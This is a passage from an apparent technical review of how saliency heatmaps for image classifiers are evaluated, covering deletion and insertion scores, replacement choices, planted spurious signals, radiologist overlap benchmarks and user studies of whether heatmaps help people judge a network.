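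Averaging maps over categories had a larger effect on the ranking. Plain attention maps are not category-specific, so Poolpol and colleagues averaged the other methods' maps over the three categories to make the comparison fair. Under attention masking, this worsened Grad-CAM's deletion score from 0.336 to 0.475, behind plain last-layer attention at 0.407. The test measures confidence in one category, which gives an advantage to maps drawn for that category. A vendor who compares Grad-CAM with an attention map may therefore be measuring this advantage as well as any difference in faithfulness.

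### Choosing what to put in the gap

In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) tested 11 replacements for removed pixels on a ResNet-50, including noise, single colours, local averages and versions of the image with some fine or coarse detail taken out. They scored more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 ImageNet photographs. The deletion ranking changed considerably depending on the replacement, so a developer could choose one that made a favoured method look best.

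This can happen even with a network simple enough to read. Let the output be

f = 3a + b

for an image with a = 1 and b = 6. Setting a to zero lowers the output by 3, and setting b to zero lowers it by 6, so the best ranking puts b first. Gradient × input, which gives scores of 3 and 6, produces that ranking. If the software instead darkens each feature by 1, the output falls by 3 for a and by 1 for b. Now the best ranking puts a first, which is what the plain gradient gives, with scores of 3 and 1. Both methods describe the function correctly, and the replacement determines which of them wins. Picard and colleagues report a similar split for linear models in general. Gradient × input, integrated gradients and occlusion are optimal when zeros replace the features, while the plain gradient and SmoothGrad are optimal when the software adds random noise.

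Insertion rankings were much more stable, but Picard and colleagues found a worrying reason for this. They measured how far an image was from the training data by comparing the network's internal representation of it with that of the nearest training image. On average, 80% of the insertion score came from images far from the training data, because the test starts from a blank image. Most of the deletion score came from images that were still fairly close to the training data. A high insertion score may therefore mostly reflect how quickly a method makes the image resemble the training data to the network.

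A good replacement should remove the information in a region and leave the image looking normal to the network. None of the existing replacements tested did both. The more information a replacement removed, the stranger the image became. Many replacements were not neutral, since the network confidently assigned a category to images made up entirely of the replacement.

Filling the removed region with realistic scenery from an image generator can also give misleading scores. If a classifier recognises huskies by the snow, a faithful heatmap marks the snow, and the generator replaces it with more snow. The classifier's output stays the same, so the faithful heatmap gets a bad score. This method works well only if the network ignores the background, and whether it does is often what the assessor is trying to find out.

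Picard and colleagues propose optimising a replacement image for each network so that the inputs to the network's last layer are as close to zero as possible. This image offered a better compromise than the existing replacements, though the optimisation may not find the best image. Because each network gets a different replacement, the resulting scores would also be hard to use for comparing networks.

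Vandersmissen and Oramas concluded, more reassuringly, that the way pixels are removed has little effect on which explanation scores better. They replaced pixels with the average colour, a blur or random noise, and removed either single pixels or 9-by-9 squares. The scores under different settings had rank correlations between 0.78 and 0.97. However, they tested fewer replacements than Picard and colleagues, and they seem to have correlated scores across images and then averaged over the methods. If so, a high correlation shows that the same images score well under both settings, but the best-scoring attribution method could still differ.

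### Whether the scores agree with each other

Tomsett and colleagues tested the scores themselves, using checks borrowed from psychology, where researchers ask whether different examiners would give a person similar marks. Their experiment compared four attribution methods and an edge detector on one small network, which correctly labelled 86% of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images.

When the most important pixels were removed first, gradient × input scored best with the dataset's average colour as the replacement, and SHAP scored best with random colours. The ranking reversed when the least important pixels were removed first, a test in which a good heatmap should leave the output almost unchanged. The edge detector and a method related to LRP then ranked highest, and gradient × input ranked last.

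Tomsett and colleagues attribute the edge detector's success to the images, since the detector ignores the network. It gives its lowest scores to evenly coloured areas, and painting over part of a blue sky with the average colour removes little that any classifier would need. A developer who reports a perturbation score should therefore also report the scores of an edge detector and a random ranking on the same network and images. Without them, an assessor cannot tell whether a score of 0.35 is good.

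Tomsett and colleagues also asked whether the methods ranked in the same order on every image. They used Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − D_o/D_e

D_o is the observed disagreement between the rankings for different images, and D_e is the disagreement expected by chance. Identical rankings give an alpha of 1 and random ones give about 0. Researchers often regard values below 0.65 as unreliable. The highest alpha in the experiment was 0.48, and it fell to 0.37 without the edge detector, which had scored consistently badly on that test. Many of the other values were below 0.2. The method that is best on average may therefore be far from the best on the X-ray being assessed. The experiment covered a single network, and Tomsett and colleagues present it as proof that such scores can be unreliable, not that they always are.

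Deletion and insertion scores can also conflict. Vandersmissen and Oramas adjusted both scores so that higher meant better and found correlations of −0.64 to −0.72 between them for every attribution method. They conclude that the two scores reflect opposite ideas of a good explanation. But the cause may be simpler, because they calculated these correlations across photographs. If the network's output for a photograph is very high to begin with, it tends to stay high during deletion and to reach a high level during insertion. The photograph then gets a bad deletion score and a good insertion score, regardless of the heatmap's quality.

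Some disagreement would remain even with perfect measurements. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that three common criteria can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Two of the criteria correspond closely to deletion and insertion. Comprehensiveness measures how far the output falls when the marked features disappear, and sufficiency measures how much of the output survives when only they remain. A small network for X-rays shows how the two come apart:

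f = 0.6 · max(lesion, tag) + 0.4 · fluid

All three cues are present with a strength of 1, so the output is 1. One heatmap marks only the lesion and another marks only the fluid.

| Heatmap marks | Output with only that cue | Output without that cue |
|---|---|---|
| Lesion | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Fluid | 0.4 | 0.6 |

The lesion heatmap scores better on sufficiency because the lesion alone preserves more of the output than the fluid alone. The fluid heatmap scores better on comprehensiveness because the output falls only when the fluid is removed. When the lesion is removed, the model can still use the tag, but it has no substitute for the fluid. Both results are correct, and better replacement values would not make them agree.

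Shanklin and colleagues argue that the general demand for faithfulness leaves three choices open: which altered inputs to compare with the original, which change in output supports the explanation, and how to combine the results into one number. The purpose of the explanation has to determine these choices. Their argument concerns the notices that American lenders must send to rejected applicants, but it also applies to assessing image classifiers. An assessor who worries that a hospital tag could trigger a diagnosis by itself needs a test of sufficiency. If a hospital is about to stop using tags and wants to know whether its diagnoses will change, it needs a test of removal. No purpose can justify black patches that wreck every prediction, because that is a measurement error, which Shanklin and colleagues distinguish from a choice of criterion.

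### Images with built-in answers

Another way to score heatmaps is to make artificial images in which the right answer is known. Tjoa and Guan (2020), in *Quantifying Explainability of Saliency Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, generated pictures of simple cells in nine types, plus a tenth category with no cell. Some types differed only in a bar across the middle, the colour of the border or the number of tails. For each picture, the program also drew an ideal heatmap that marked the distinguishing feature strongly and the rest of the cell weakly. They trained three kinds of network, which reached average accuracies between 95% and 99%, and compared eight attribution methods with the ideal heatmaps by two measures:

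precision = correctly marked pixels / all marked pixels

recall = correctly marked pixels / all pixels that should be marked

Recall was generally low. Most methods marked the edges of the cells and left their interiors blank. DeconvNet had fairly high recall, but only because it scattered marks widely, which gave it low precision.

These results are weaker evidence about faithfulness than they seem, because Tjoa and Guan decided which pixels should count, and they acknowledge that this involved human judgement. A network could recognise a bar by its two long edges alone, in which case a faithful heatmap would mark only the edges and receive a low recall. They also trained a network to produce heatmaps that match the ideal ones, but such training rewards plausibility and does not ensure that the network uses the pixels it marks. A ground truth for faithfulness has to record what the network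 relies on, which requires control over the network's training as well as the images.

### Whether good heatmap scores go with good networks

Samek and colleagues suggested that perturbation scores might also measure the quality of the network itself. A perturbation test uses the network's own predictions, so it doesn't need labelled images. If better networks had higher scores, a hospital could use its unlabelled X-rays to estimate the quality of a classifier.

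To test this, they trained one network on CIFAR-10 and measured its accuracy and AOPC at several stages of training, and both rose together. They published the two curves without a correlation coefficient, called the result "first evidence", and limited the idea to networks of the same design. They reasoned that a well-trained network picks up the relevant structures in an image, while a poorly trained one relies on general statistics of the whole image.

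The experiment can't show that this reasoning is correct. AOPC is the starting output minus an average, so it can never exceed the starting output. The output of a network that is 99% confident can fall further than that of one that is 60% confident, and networks usually become more confident during training. AOPC might have risen for that reason alone. Samek and colleagues did not compare it with average confidence, which also needs no labels and takes far less computation.

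A network with a serious fault can also get an excellent score. Suppose a classifier relies entirely on a hospital tag that fits into one square. With a faithful heatmap, its output falls from 1 to 0 at the first of 100 replacements, for an AOPC of 0.99. A sound classifier might use a lesion that covers 20 squares and lose its confidence evenly as they are replaced, which gives a lower AOPC of 0.90 because its evidence is more spread out.

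In *Studying and Exploiting the Relationship Between Model Accuracy and Explanation Quality*, Jia, Frank and colleagues collected more data and used a different measure of quality. They compared each heatmap with an expert's marking of the object and calculated the chance that a random pixel inside the marking was brighter than a random pixel outside it. A heatmap no better than chance scores 0.5. The score measures only plausibility, because a network may rely on something outside the marking. They trained seven networks on two collections, one of 11,788 photographs of 200 kinds of bird and the other of 534 photographs that may or may not show kahikatea, a New Zealand conifer. For the birds, the expert marking was only a box around the animal.

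Across the seven networks, accuracy correlated with heatmap quality at 0.52 to 0.75 for the birds and 0.67 to 0.79 for the trees, depending on the attribution method. Jia and colleagues call this a strong correlation, but with only seven networks, a correlation has to exceed about 0.75 to be significant at the usual 5% level, and only one of the eight correlations does.

The result for the birds also depends on a single network, AlexNet. This network, the oldest design, produced poor heatmaps and was right on 49.5% of the test photographs, while the other six were right on 61% to 77%. Recalculating the correlations from the published figures without AlexNet gives values between about −0.5 and 0.2, so heatmap quality did not reliably indicate which of the other six was more accurate. For the trees, the best network was right on only six more of the 108 test photographs than the worst.

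Jia and colleagues also followed each network through 50 rounds of training. Accuracy and heatmap quality were positively correlated in every case, with coefficients from 0.21 to 0.97. As in Samek and colleagues' experiment, both improve as training proceeds, so they would correlate even if neither influenced the other.

Their most useful experiment concerned a practical choice. They trained on only 20% of the tree photographs, kept 10% for validation and tested on the remaining 70%. Each training run produced 50 versions of a network, and they chose among them by

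score = α · accuracy + (1 − α) · heatmap quality

where both quantities come from the validation photographs. With α = 0, the choice depends on heatmaps alone. The score's correlation with test accuracy was then between 0.43 and 0.60, averaged over ten repetitions. With α = 1, which uses validation accuracy alone, it was between 0.74 and 0.87. A mixture did best for all seven networks, but the improvement over accuracy alone ranged from 0.002 to 0.055.

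The accuracy of the chosen version changed little. At an equal weighting, five networks improved and two got worse, with an average gain of less than 0.2 percentage points. Picking the best α for each network after seeing the test results gives larger gains, but a developer could not do this in practice. Extra evidence should help most when the validation set is small, and this one had only about 53 photographs. Even so, their labels were a better guide than the heatmaps, which also required an expert to mark the trees by hand.

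A stronger correlation would still not replace direct testing. Researchers would have to measure the accuracy of many classifiers on labelled X-rays to establish it for chest X-rays, and the result would hold only for classifiers and hospitals like those in the study. An assessor would learn only that networks with better heatmaps tend to be more accurate, but the hospital needs to know how many cases of disease this network will miss. The correlation is also likely to fail for a network that relies on a spurious signal, as in the hospital tag example.

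A perturbation score might still serve as a low-effort alarm between labelled tests, if a sudden change in it prompted someone to check the network. To be worth using, it would have to warn earlier or more reliably than the network's average confidence, and none of these experiments compared the two. Labelling 300 randomly chosen X-rays from the new hospital would be enough to estimate an accuracy of about 90% to within roughly three and a half percentage points.

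## Looking for a hidden fault with heatmaps

An assessor mainly needs to know whether a particular network relies on a spurious signal that nobody has noticed, and whether its heatmaps would reveal it. Which attribution method scores best on average is rarely important for this purpose. Researchers have used heatmaps to find faults in classifiers, and have also planted faults to measure how well heatmaps expose them.

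### The source tag on the horse pictures

The best-known success is the discovery that a classifier recognised horses by a source tag, a small copyright notice in the corner of the picture. *Analyzing Classifiers* (Bach, Montavon and colleagues, 2015) reported it first, and Lapuschkin and colleagues later examined it in more detail. The classifier used Fisher vectors instead of a deep network, so the researchers had to adapt LRP to draw heatmaps for it. Heatmaps have since exposed similar faults in deep networks, including COVID-19 classifiers that relied on letters printed on the X-rays.

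The horse classifier's test scores did not reveal its fault. Its average precision, which measures how well a classifier ranks pictures with a horse above pictures without one, was 80.45%, close to the 81.60% of the deep network in the same experiment. Over all 20 categories the gap was much wider, with 59.99% for the older technique and 72.12% for the deep network, so horses looked like a category in which the older technique worked almost as well.

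Besides the heatmap that revealed the tag, Bach and colleagues examined the average heatmap of a random sample of horse pictures. The bottom left corner, where the tags were, stood out there too, so the problem wasn't limited to the first picture. Averaging worked because the tag was always in roughly the same place. It would have blurred out a signal whose position varied from picture to picture.

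Since about a fifth of the horse pictures carried the tag, the chance that ten random ones would all lack it is

0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11

With 30 pictures, the chance falls to about 0.1%. These odds assume the viewer notices the tag whenever the heatmap highlights it. A viewer who overlooks it half the time has a 35% chance of missing the tag in all ten pictures. The fault was also unusually easy to find because it was common, visible and well away from the horse.

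Lapuschkin and colleagues' edits confirmed the fault that the heatmap had suggested. An assessor learns more from pasting the tag onto a picture of a sports car, which changed the answer to "horse", than from cutting it out of a horse picture, because pasting shows that the tag can cause a wrong answer by itself. Cutting the tag out hardly affected the deep network, so that edit had probably not just spoiled the picture. Pasting a meaningless patch of the same size onto the car would have been a useful further control.

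The older classifier's heatmaps for boats mostly highlighted the water. Bach and colleagues predicted that it would do badly on boats out of the water, and Lapuschkin and colleagues tested it on a picture of a shipwreck on land. The classifier scored the picture strongly against "boat" and labelled it "aeroplane", while the outline of the wreck still counted as evidence for a boat in the deep network. This is only one picture, but it illustrates how a heatmap can help an assessor choose the next test. Relying on water might do little harm in a program that sorts harbour photographs.

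To measure how much a classifier used the surroundings of an object, Bach and colleagues calculated

μ = (average relevance per pixel outside the object's box) / (average relevance per pixel inside it)

Once someone has drawn boxes around the objects, software can calculate μ for thousands of pictures without anyone looking at the heatmaps. But a high value alone does not indicate a fault. Bach and colleagues thought it reasonable for a classifier to use rail tracks as evidence of a train, yet relevance on rail tracks raises μ just as relevance on a source tag does.

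Lapuschkin and colleagues attribute the deep network's better behaviour partly to its earlier training on ImageNet, which includes zebras and sorrel horses. The network had therefore learned what such animals look like before it was trained on the smaller collection with the tags. Even so, it learned to use the padding around aeroplane pictures.

### Planting a fault on purpose

Successes like the horse tag do not show how often heatmaps reveal a fault, because nobody hears about the faults that heatmaps miss. Measuring this requires networks with known faults. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained such networks on three tasks: estimating a child's age group from a hand X-ray, grading arthritis in knee X-rays, and identifying dog breeds.

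In each task, the researchers added one of three signals to the training images of a single category:

- a hospital tag with the letters "MGH"
- a pattern of vertical stripes
- a blur over the background

In the hand X-rays, the affected category was pre-puberty. To check that a network had come to depend on a signal, they calculated a spurious score. For an affected category c, it is

S = P(the answer is c with the signal added, given that it was not c without it)

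Suppose a network assigns 100 untagged X-rays to age groups other than pre-puberty. If adding the tag moves 90 of them to pre-puberty, the score is 0.90. Adebayo and colleagues counted a network as faulty if its score was above 0.85. They counted it as clean if its score was below 0.1 for every category and all three signals. This calculation repeats the sports car test on many images and needs no heatmaps.

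They then used SSIM, the patch-by-patch comparison from the randomisation tests, to measure how similar the heatmaps were. As a rule of thumb, they treated values of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate, and anything above 0.75 as high. The table gives the results for plain gradients on the hand X-rays.

| Measure | Heatmaps compared | Tag | Blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal | Faulty network's heatmap of an image with the signal, and an ideal map that marks only the signal | 0.65 | 0.21 |
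| Cause for concern | Faulty and clean networks' heatmaps of an image without the signal | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| False alarm | Faulty and clean networks' heatmaps of an image with the signal | 0.51 | 0.48 |

A high value is good for the known-signal measure and bad for the other two. When the image contained the tag, the faulty network's heatmap marked it moderately well. SmoothGrad and integrated gradients did about as well as the plain gradient, and guided backpropagation reached 0.81.

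None of the four methods worked for the blur, even on blurred images. Guided backpropagation scored only 0.13 on the hand X-rays. A blurred background has no clear outline and covers much of the image, so a heatmap has no compact spot to highlight. Real classifiers can have this kind of fault. Adebayo and colleagues mention a hip-fracture classifier that relied on the type of scanner, which can alter the brightness or grain of an entire X-ray.

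Given the false-alarm results, a highlighted tag is not enough evidence of a fault. Adebayo and colleagues also compared the clean networks' heatmaps with the ideal map for a network that depends on the tag, which marks only the tag. For plain gradients on the hand X-rays, the similarity was 0.56, not far below the 0.65 of the faulty networks. For dog breeds, the clean networks' heatmaps were slightly closer to the ideal map than the faulty networks' were, at 0.76 compared with 0.71.

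Some of these false alarms may reflect a slight, real sensitivity to the tag. The spurious score counts only answers that change to a particular category, so a tag could shift a clean network's scores without being counted. The plain gradient would register that sensitivity. An assessor still needs to add or remove the tag to find out whether it changes any diagnoses.

### What a similarity of 0.37 means

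Adebayo and colleagues conclude from the cause-for-concern measure that heatmaps do not reveal the tag or the stripes to someone who does not already know about them. They argue that nothing will alert the viewer if a faulty network's heatmaps of ordinary images look just like a clean network's.

The numbers do not fit this argument well. On the researchers' scale, 0.37 is weak similarity, and the values for SmoothGrad and integrated gradients were 0.39 and 0.35. The faulty and clean networks' heatmaps therefore differed considerably, even on images without the tag. Of the four methods, only guided backpropagation produced similar heatmaps (0.75), and its heatmaps had also stayed the same when researchers scrambled a network's weights.

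The conclusion may still be right for a different reason. An assessor has no fault-free network to compare with, and would install that network if it were available. Without the comparison, the assessor cannot tell whether the heatmap would look different if the network had no fault.

The difference may not come from the fault, because two clean networks that start training from different random weights can also produce different gradient maps. Interpreting 0.37 requires knowing how similar the heatmaps of two clean networks are, which the published tables do not include. If that similarity were also about 0.37, the planted tag would have made no measurable difference.

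The cause-for-concern measure also assumes that the viewer examines only images without the signal, where a heatmap cannot highlight it. The people who discovered the horse tag had not known about it beforehand, but they found it because a fifth of the horse pictures contained it. Heatmaps have a reasonable chance of revealing an unknown signal if it is compact, visible and present in the images examined.

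An assessor can improve these odds by choosing the right images. A spurious signal must occur in the training data but may be absent from the assessor's own X-rays, so it helps to ask the developer for a random sample of training images from each category. Adebayo and colleagues add that the heatmap should explain the category associated with the signal. If the network has learned to associate a tag with pre-puberty, for example, the assessor would need the heatmap for "pre-puberty".

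### Whether viewers rejected the faulty network

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to judge networks that classified dog breeds. About half had trained a machine-learning model before, and 52 were unfamiliar with the subject. The researchers told one randomly chosen group, but not the other, about possible spurious signals. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend the network on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The table shows the median ratings.

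| What participants saw | Clean network, not told | Clean network, told | Faulty network, not told | Faulty network, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The concept scores came from a method called TCAV. The user collects example images of a concept, such as images with a tag, and the software finds the direction in the network's internal representation that separates them from other images. It then calculates how moving in that direction affects the score for a category. The influential training images were those whose removal from training would most change the network's error on a given picture.

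Only the participants who were warned about possible faults and saw concept scores rejected the faulty network, giving it a median rating of 2. Participants who saw heatmaps and had the same warning gave it a 3, which is neither a recommendation nor a rejection.

Some evidence favours the heatmaps. Among participants who had no warning, those who saw heatmaps gave the clean network a median rating of 4 and the faulty one a 3, while those who saw only predictions gave both a 4. Adebayo and colleagues mark the heatmap viewers' rating of the faulty network as statistically significant. But a one-point difference between medians is weak evidence here, because participants who had a warning but saw only predictions rated the faulty network a point higher than the clean one, although they had no explanation to base this on.

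Unlike heatmaps, concept scores express the network's dependence on the tag as a number, so the viewer does not have to spot anything in a picture. But somebody has to think of testing for a tag. When the researchers tested only ordinary medical concepts, such as the wrist and finger joints, they found no significant difference between the faulty and clean networks. The method also failed to detect the blur, even when they tested for it directly. They tried having software suggest concepts by automatically dividing images into segments, but this isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples.

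The study provides less evidence about how specialists would perform. A radiologist who sees a highlighted hospital tag knows at once that it is not a sign of disease, while a participant looking at dogs may have been unsure which features were relevant.

### Information that people cannot see

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues, 2022) disputes the claim that explanations are ineffective against unknown signals. The paper examines whether heatmaps contain any information about a hidden fault, even if people cannot recognise it. It replaces the human viewer with a detector, a second classifier that takes one explanation and predicts whether a faulty or a clean network produced it.

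The researchers trained 100 faulty and 100 clean networks for each planted signal. They trained the detector on the explanations of 70 networks of each kind, then tested it on the other 30 of each kind with new images. The detector's accuracy is the explainer divergence score, and guessing would give 0.5.

The idea comes from information theory. If the detector is as good as possible, its average loss in bits is

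loss = 1 − D(explanations from faulty networks, explanations from clean networks)

where D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far two distributions differ. If the two kinds of network produce the same distribution of heatmaps, D is 0 and the detector can only guess. If the distributions do not overlap at all, D is 1 and a perfect detector makes no mistakes. Cardozo and colleagues report accuracy instead of the loss because real detectors fell short of this ideal and the loss was difficult to estimate.

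The table shows the detector's accuracy with integrated gradients. The researchers used two collections of artificial images: dSprites, with simple flat shapes, and 3dshapes, with simple three-dimensional scenes. The last column covers only images that did not contain the signal and belonged to categories unrelated to it.

| Images | Planted signal | All heatmaps | Unrelated categories, no signal in the image |
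|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | Small square | 79.9% | 59.0% |
| dSprites | Vertical stripe | 83.1% | 68.9% |
| dSprites | Noise over the whole image | 71.7% | 61.0% |
| 3dshapes | Small square | 100% | 100% |
| 3dshapes | Vertical stripe | 99.6% | 99.7% |
| 3dshapes | Noise over the whole image | 98.7% | 98.4% |

On 3dshapes, the detector almost always recognised a faulty network from a heatmap of an image unrelated to the fault. Cardozo and colleagues report that these heatmaps contain no obvious sign a person could use. The detector's success fits the low cause-for-concern values, which also indicated that faulty and clean networks produce different heatmaps.

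The detector is of limited use to an assessor because whoever trains it has to know the planted signal beforehand. It learned from 140 labelled networks, and every faulty one contained the same signal. Someone who already knows the signal could paste it onto some images and calculate the spurious score with much less work. A detector that learned from some signals and then recognised networks with entirely different ones would be far more valuable, but the experiment did not test that.

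It is also unclear what the detector recognised. For comparison, Cardozo and colleagues constructed ideal heatmaps for a simple task with a planted stripe. For an unrelated category with no stripe in the image, these heatmaps mark the object's shape whether or not the network is faulty. The detector was right on 49% of them, no better than guessing. Its success on the corresponding real heatmaps must therefore come from something other than a clear indication of which region mattered, perhaps small side effects of training on altered images. A clearer heatmap might contain less of this information.

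Cardozo and colleagues also criticise the SSIM measures. In the stripe task, the cause-for-concern value was 0.991 for ideal heatmaps and 0.996 for random noise, so it barely distinguished the two. SSIM values therefore need a comparison with random heatmaps. But Adebayo and colleagues had found values far below 0.1 for pairs of random images, so the two teams probably scaled their heatmaps differently, and the criticism does not show that 0.37 would also be a typical value for noise.

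### Comparing heatmaps with radiologists' markings

Medical researchers often evaluate heatmaps by measuring whether they highlight the area that experts marked as diseased, rather than by planting a fault. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (2022), by Saporta, Gui and colleagues, tested seven attribution methods this way on ten findings, including medical devices and fluid around the lungs. Two radiologists drew the reference outlines, and three others marked the same X-rays to provide a human benchmark.

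The researchers used two scores. The overlap, or IoU, is the area inside both markings divided by the area inside at least one. The hit rate is the share of X-rays in which the brightest point of the heatmap lies inside the reference outline. For the radiologists, the hit rate uses the point they chose as most representative.

A preprint of the article reports that Grad-CAM with the DenseNet121 network generally did best. On average, its overlap was still 26.6% lower than that of the benchmark radiologists, and its hit rate was 29.4% lower. The largest gap was for lung lesions, where its overlap was 76.2% lower. Grad-CAM had better overlap than the radiologists for two findings. One was consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material), where its overlap was 56.1% higher. Experts may disagree about the borders of such a diffuse condition, so their outlines are not an exact standard.

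Grad-CAM did worse on findings that were small or had long or irregular shapes. Its coarse grid explains at least part of this. Suppose a tube 4 pixels wide runs straight through grid cells 32 pixels wide. A heatmap that marks exactly the cells the tube crosses has an overlap (IoU) of 4/32, or 0.125, even though it is in the right place. The network was excellent at telling X-rays with a medical device from those without one, with an AUROC of 0.969 (1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing), but the average overlap for devices was only 0.163.

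A low score could also mean that the network relied on something else. Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to know whether the network or the attribution method is responsible for poor localisation. Overlap with an expert's markings measures plausibility, and the result depends on both the network and the method:

| Heatmap | Network relies on the lesion | Network relies on a tag |
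|---|---|---|
| Faithful | High overlap | Low overlap |
| Marks the lesion whatever the network uses | High overlap | High overlap |
| Marks the wrong place whatever the network uses | Low overlap | Low overlap |

Overlap can therefore be high even if the network relies on a tag, or low even if it relies on the lesion. The score could help assess the network if other tests had shown that the heatmaps were faithful. It could help assess the heatmap method if the researchers had controlled what the network learned, as in the experiments with planted faults.

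The main comparison also covered only X-rays in which the network had correctly recognised the finding. The researchers chose these so that the network's mistakes would not count against the attribution methods. But an assessor looking for a hidden fault also needs to examine false alarms, where a spurious signal may have led to the wrong answer.

Developers still present overlap as evidence for their systems. *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* reports an average IoU of 0.72 between Grad-CAM maps and radiologists' markings on 912 CT images, with a hit rate of 0.91. This good localisation makes reliance on a mark at the edge of the scan less likely. It does not rule out reliance on a signal that affects the whole image, such as the type of scanner, because a network could combine that signal with the tumour's appearance.

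Expert ratings have the same limitation, but they can point to possible faults. In *PulmoX-Net*, which describes a chest X-ray classifier, clinicians reviewed heatmaps for 100 correct predictions and rated their plausibility at 4.39 out of 5 on average. They also noticed attention to artefacts in nine of the heatmaps. If the 100 were a random sample, the true share among correct predictions would probably be between 4% and 16%. Before relying on the average rating, an assessor should remove the artefacts from those nine X-rays and run the classifier again to see whether any diagnosis changes.

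## Giving heatmaps to the people who must judge

The clinicians who reviewed PulmoX-Net's heatmaps rated them as highly plausible, but such ratings do not show what a person can do with a heatmap. A viewer may have any of four tasks:

- predicting the network's output for a new image
- spotting which of its predictions are wrong
- making better decisions, such as diagnoses, with its help
- judging whether a hospital or company should use the network at all

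The last task is the one an assessor must do, and people can do well at the others without doing well at it. For example, doctors who agree more often with a network that is usually right may make better diagnoses on average but catch fewer of its errors.

Recent user studies often measure something else. In *MorphoSHAP* (2026), 43 participants looked at a heatmap beside a masked version of a picture and named the object, which tests whether the highlighted part is recognisable. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) asked 65 graduate students to rate from 1 to 5 whether a heatmap told them enough to understand a network's decision. They also rated, on the same scale, whether it made them trust the classification, but a high trust rating is a bad result when the classification is wrong.

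### Predicting the network's output

In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) asked 64 people with a technical background to predict whether a network would report a cat or a horse in each of 14 photographs. Before each prediction, participants studied 12 similar training images and the network's results for them. Half the participants also saw LRP heatmaps of these training images. Nobody saw heatmaps of the 14 photographs themselves.

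Participants with heatmaps were right 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for those without (p = 0.045), a difference of less than one photograph out of 14. The network reported the animal in ten of the photographs, so answering "yes" every time would have scored 71%, though participants had no way of knowing this.

Participants had the most trouble predicting the network's errors. Their predictions were right 79.4% of the time when the network correctly found the animal, 46.9% when it reported an animal that was not there, and 36.7% when it missed one. Alqaraawi and colleagues caution that their design does not support firm conclusions about these separate cases, partly because it included no photographs in which the network correctly reported no animal.

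*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021) turns this task into a general measure of usefulness:

usefulness = (accuracy after training with explanations) / (accuracy after training without them)

A value of 1 means the explanations made no difference. The heatmaps in Alqaraawi and colleagues' experiment would score 60.7/55.1, or about 1.10. Participants see explanations only during training, so a heatmap cannot reveal the answer during the test.

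In experiments with this measure, usefulness varied widely across three scenarios, including a biased classifier and a categorisation task too hard for untrained people. One control group received heatmaps from a program that marks visually striking regions without using the classifier. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports that this group predicted the classifier's decisions less accurately than people who had no explanations, so an unfaithful heatmap can be worse than none.

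### Spotting wrong predictions

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation*, showed 320 lay participants photographs with a network's label and confidence, and asked whether each label was right. One group saw nothing else. Three groups also saw a heatmap, and a fifth group saw the three most similar training images from the predicted category. The network had mislabelled two thirds of the photographs, half of those because the researchers had altered them slightly to fool it. The table shows how often participants were right.

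| Shown besides label and confidence | ImageNet categories | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Heatmap that ignores the classifier | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar training images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

Extremal perturbation searches for the regions that best preserve the network's confidence when only they remain visible. The heatmap that does not use the classifier came from a separate program that marks the most prominent object in a photograph.

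On ImageNet, the three kinds of heatmap did not differ significantly, so heatmaps that depended on the classifier gave participants no measurable advantage over one that did not. Similar training images helped significantly more than Grad-CAM. If the network mistakes a bee-eater for a lorikeet, pictures of real lorikeets make the error visible, whereas a heatmap tends to highlight the bird whether or not the label is right. But lay viewers could not see the relevant differences between dog breeds, and on that task participants who saw similar images or extremal perturbation heatmaps did significantly worse than those who saw only the confidence score.

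Nguyen and colleagues repeated the ImageNet experiment with 11 machine-learning researchers. The six who saw similar images were right 76.7% of the time, compared with 68.0% for the five who saw Grad-CAM heatmaps. The groups were very small, but the results show no sign that expertise makes heatmaps more useful.

The results for unaltered dog photographs show how a heatmap can improve overall accuracy and still hide errors. Viewers who had only the confidence score accepted 75.1% of the right labels and rejected 41.7% of the wrong ones. With extremal perturbation, they accepted 79.0% of the right labels but rejected only 32.5% of the wrong ones. If a share p of the network's labels is right, the viewers' accuracy is

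A = p · (share of right labels accepted) + (1 − p) · (share of wrong labels rejected)

In the experiment, p was 0.5 for these photographs, so the heatmaps lowered A from 58.4% to 55.8%. If viewers behaved the same way with a network that is right 90% of the time, the heatmaps would raise A from 71.8% to 74.4%. The heatmaps would look like a success in a study that reported only this average, although viewers would catch about 32 of every 100 errors with them and 42 without them.

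Nguyen and colleagues made a similar adjustment for ImageNet, weighting their results by how often the network is right in ordinary use. All three kinds of heatmap then gave higher accuracy than the confidence score alone. That includes the heatmap that ignores the classifier, which means much of the gain may not come from insight into the network.

They also compared participants' decisions with how well each heatmap matched a hand-drawn box around the object. The correlations were between −0.12 and 0.22, so a heatmap's overlap with an expert's marking is a poor predictor of whether it will help someone recognise a correct label.

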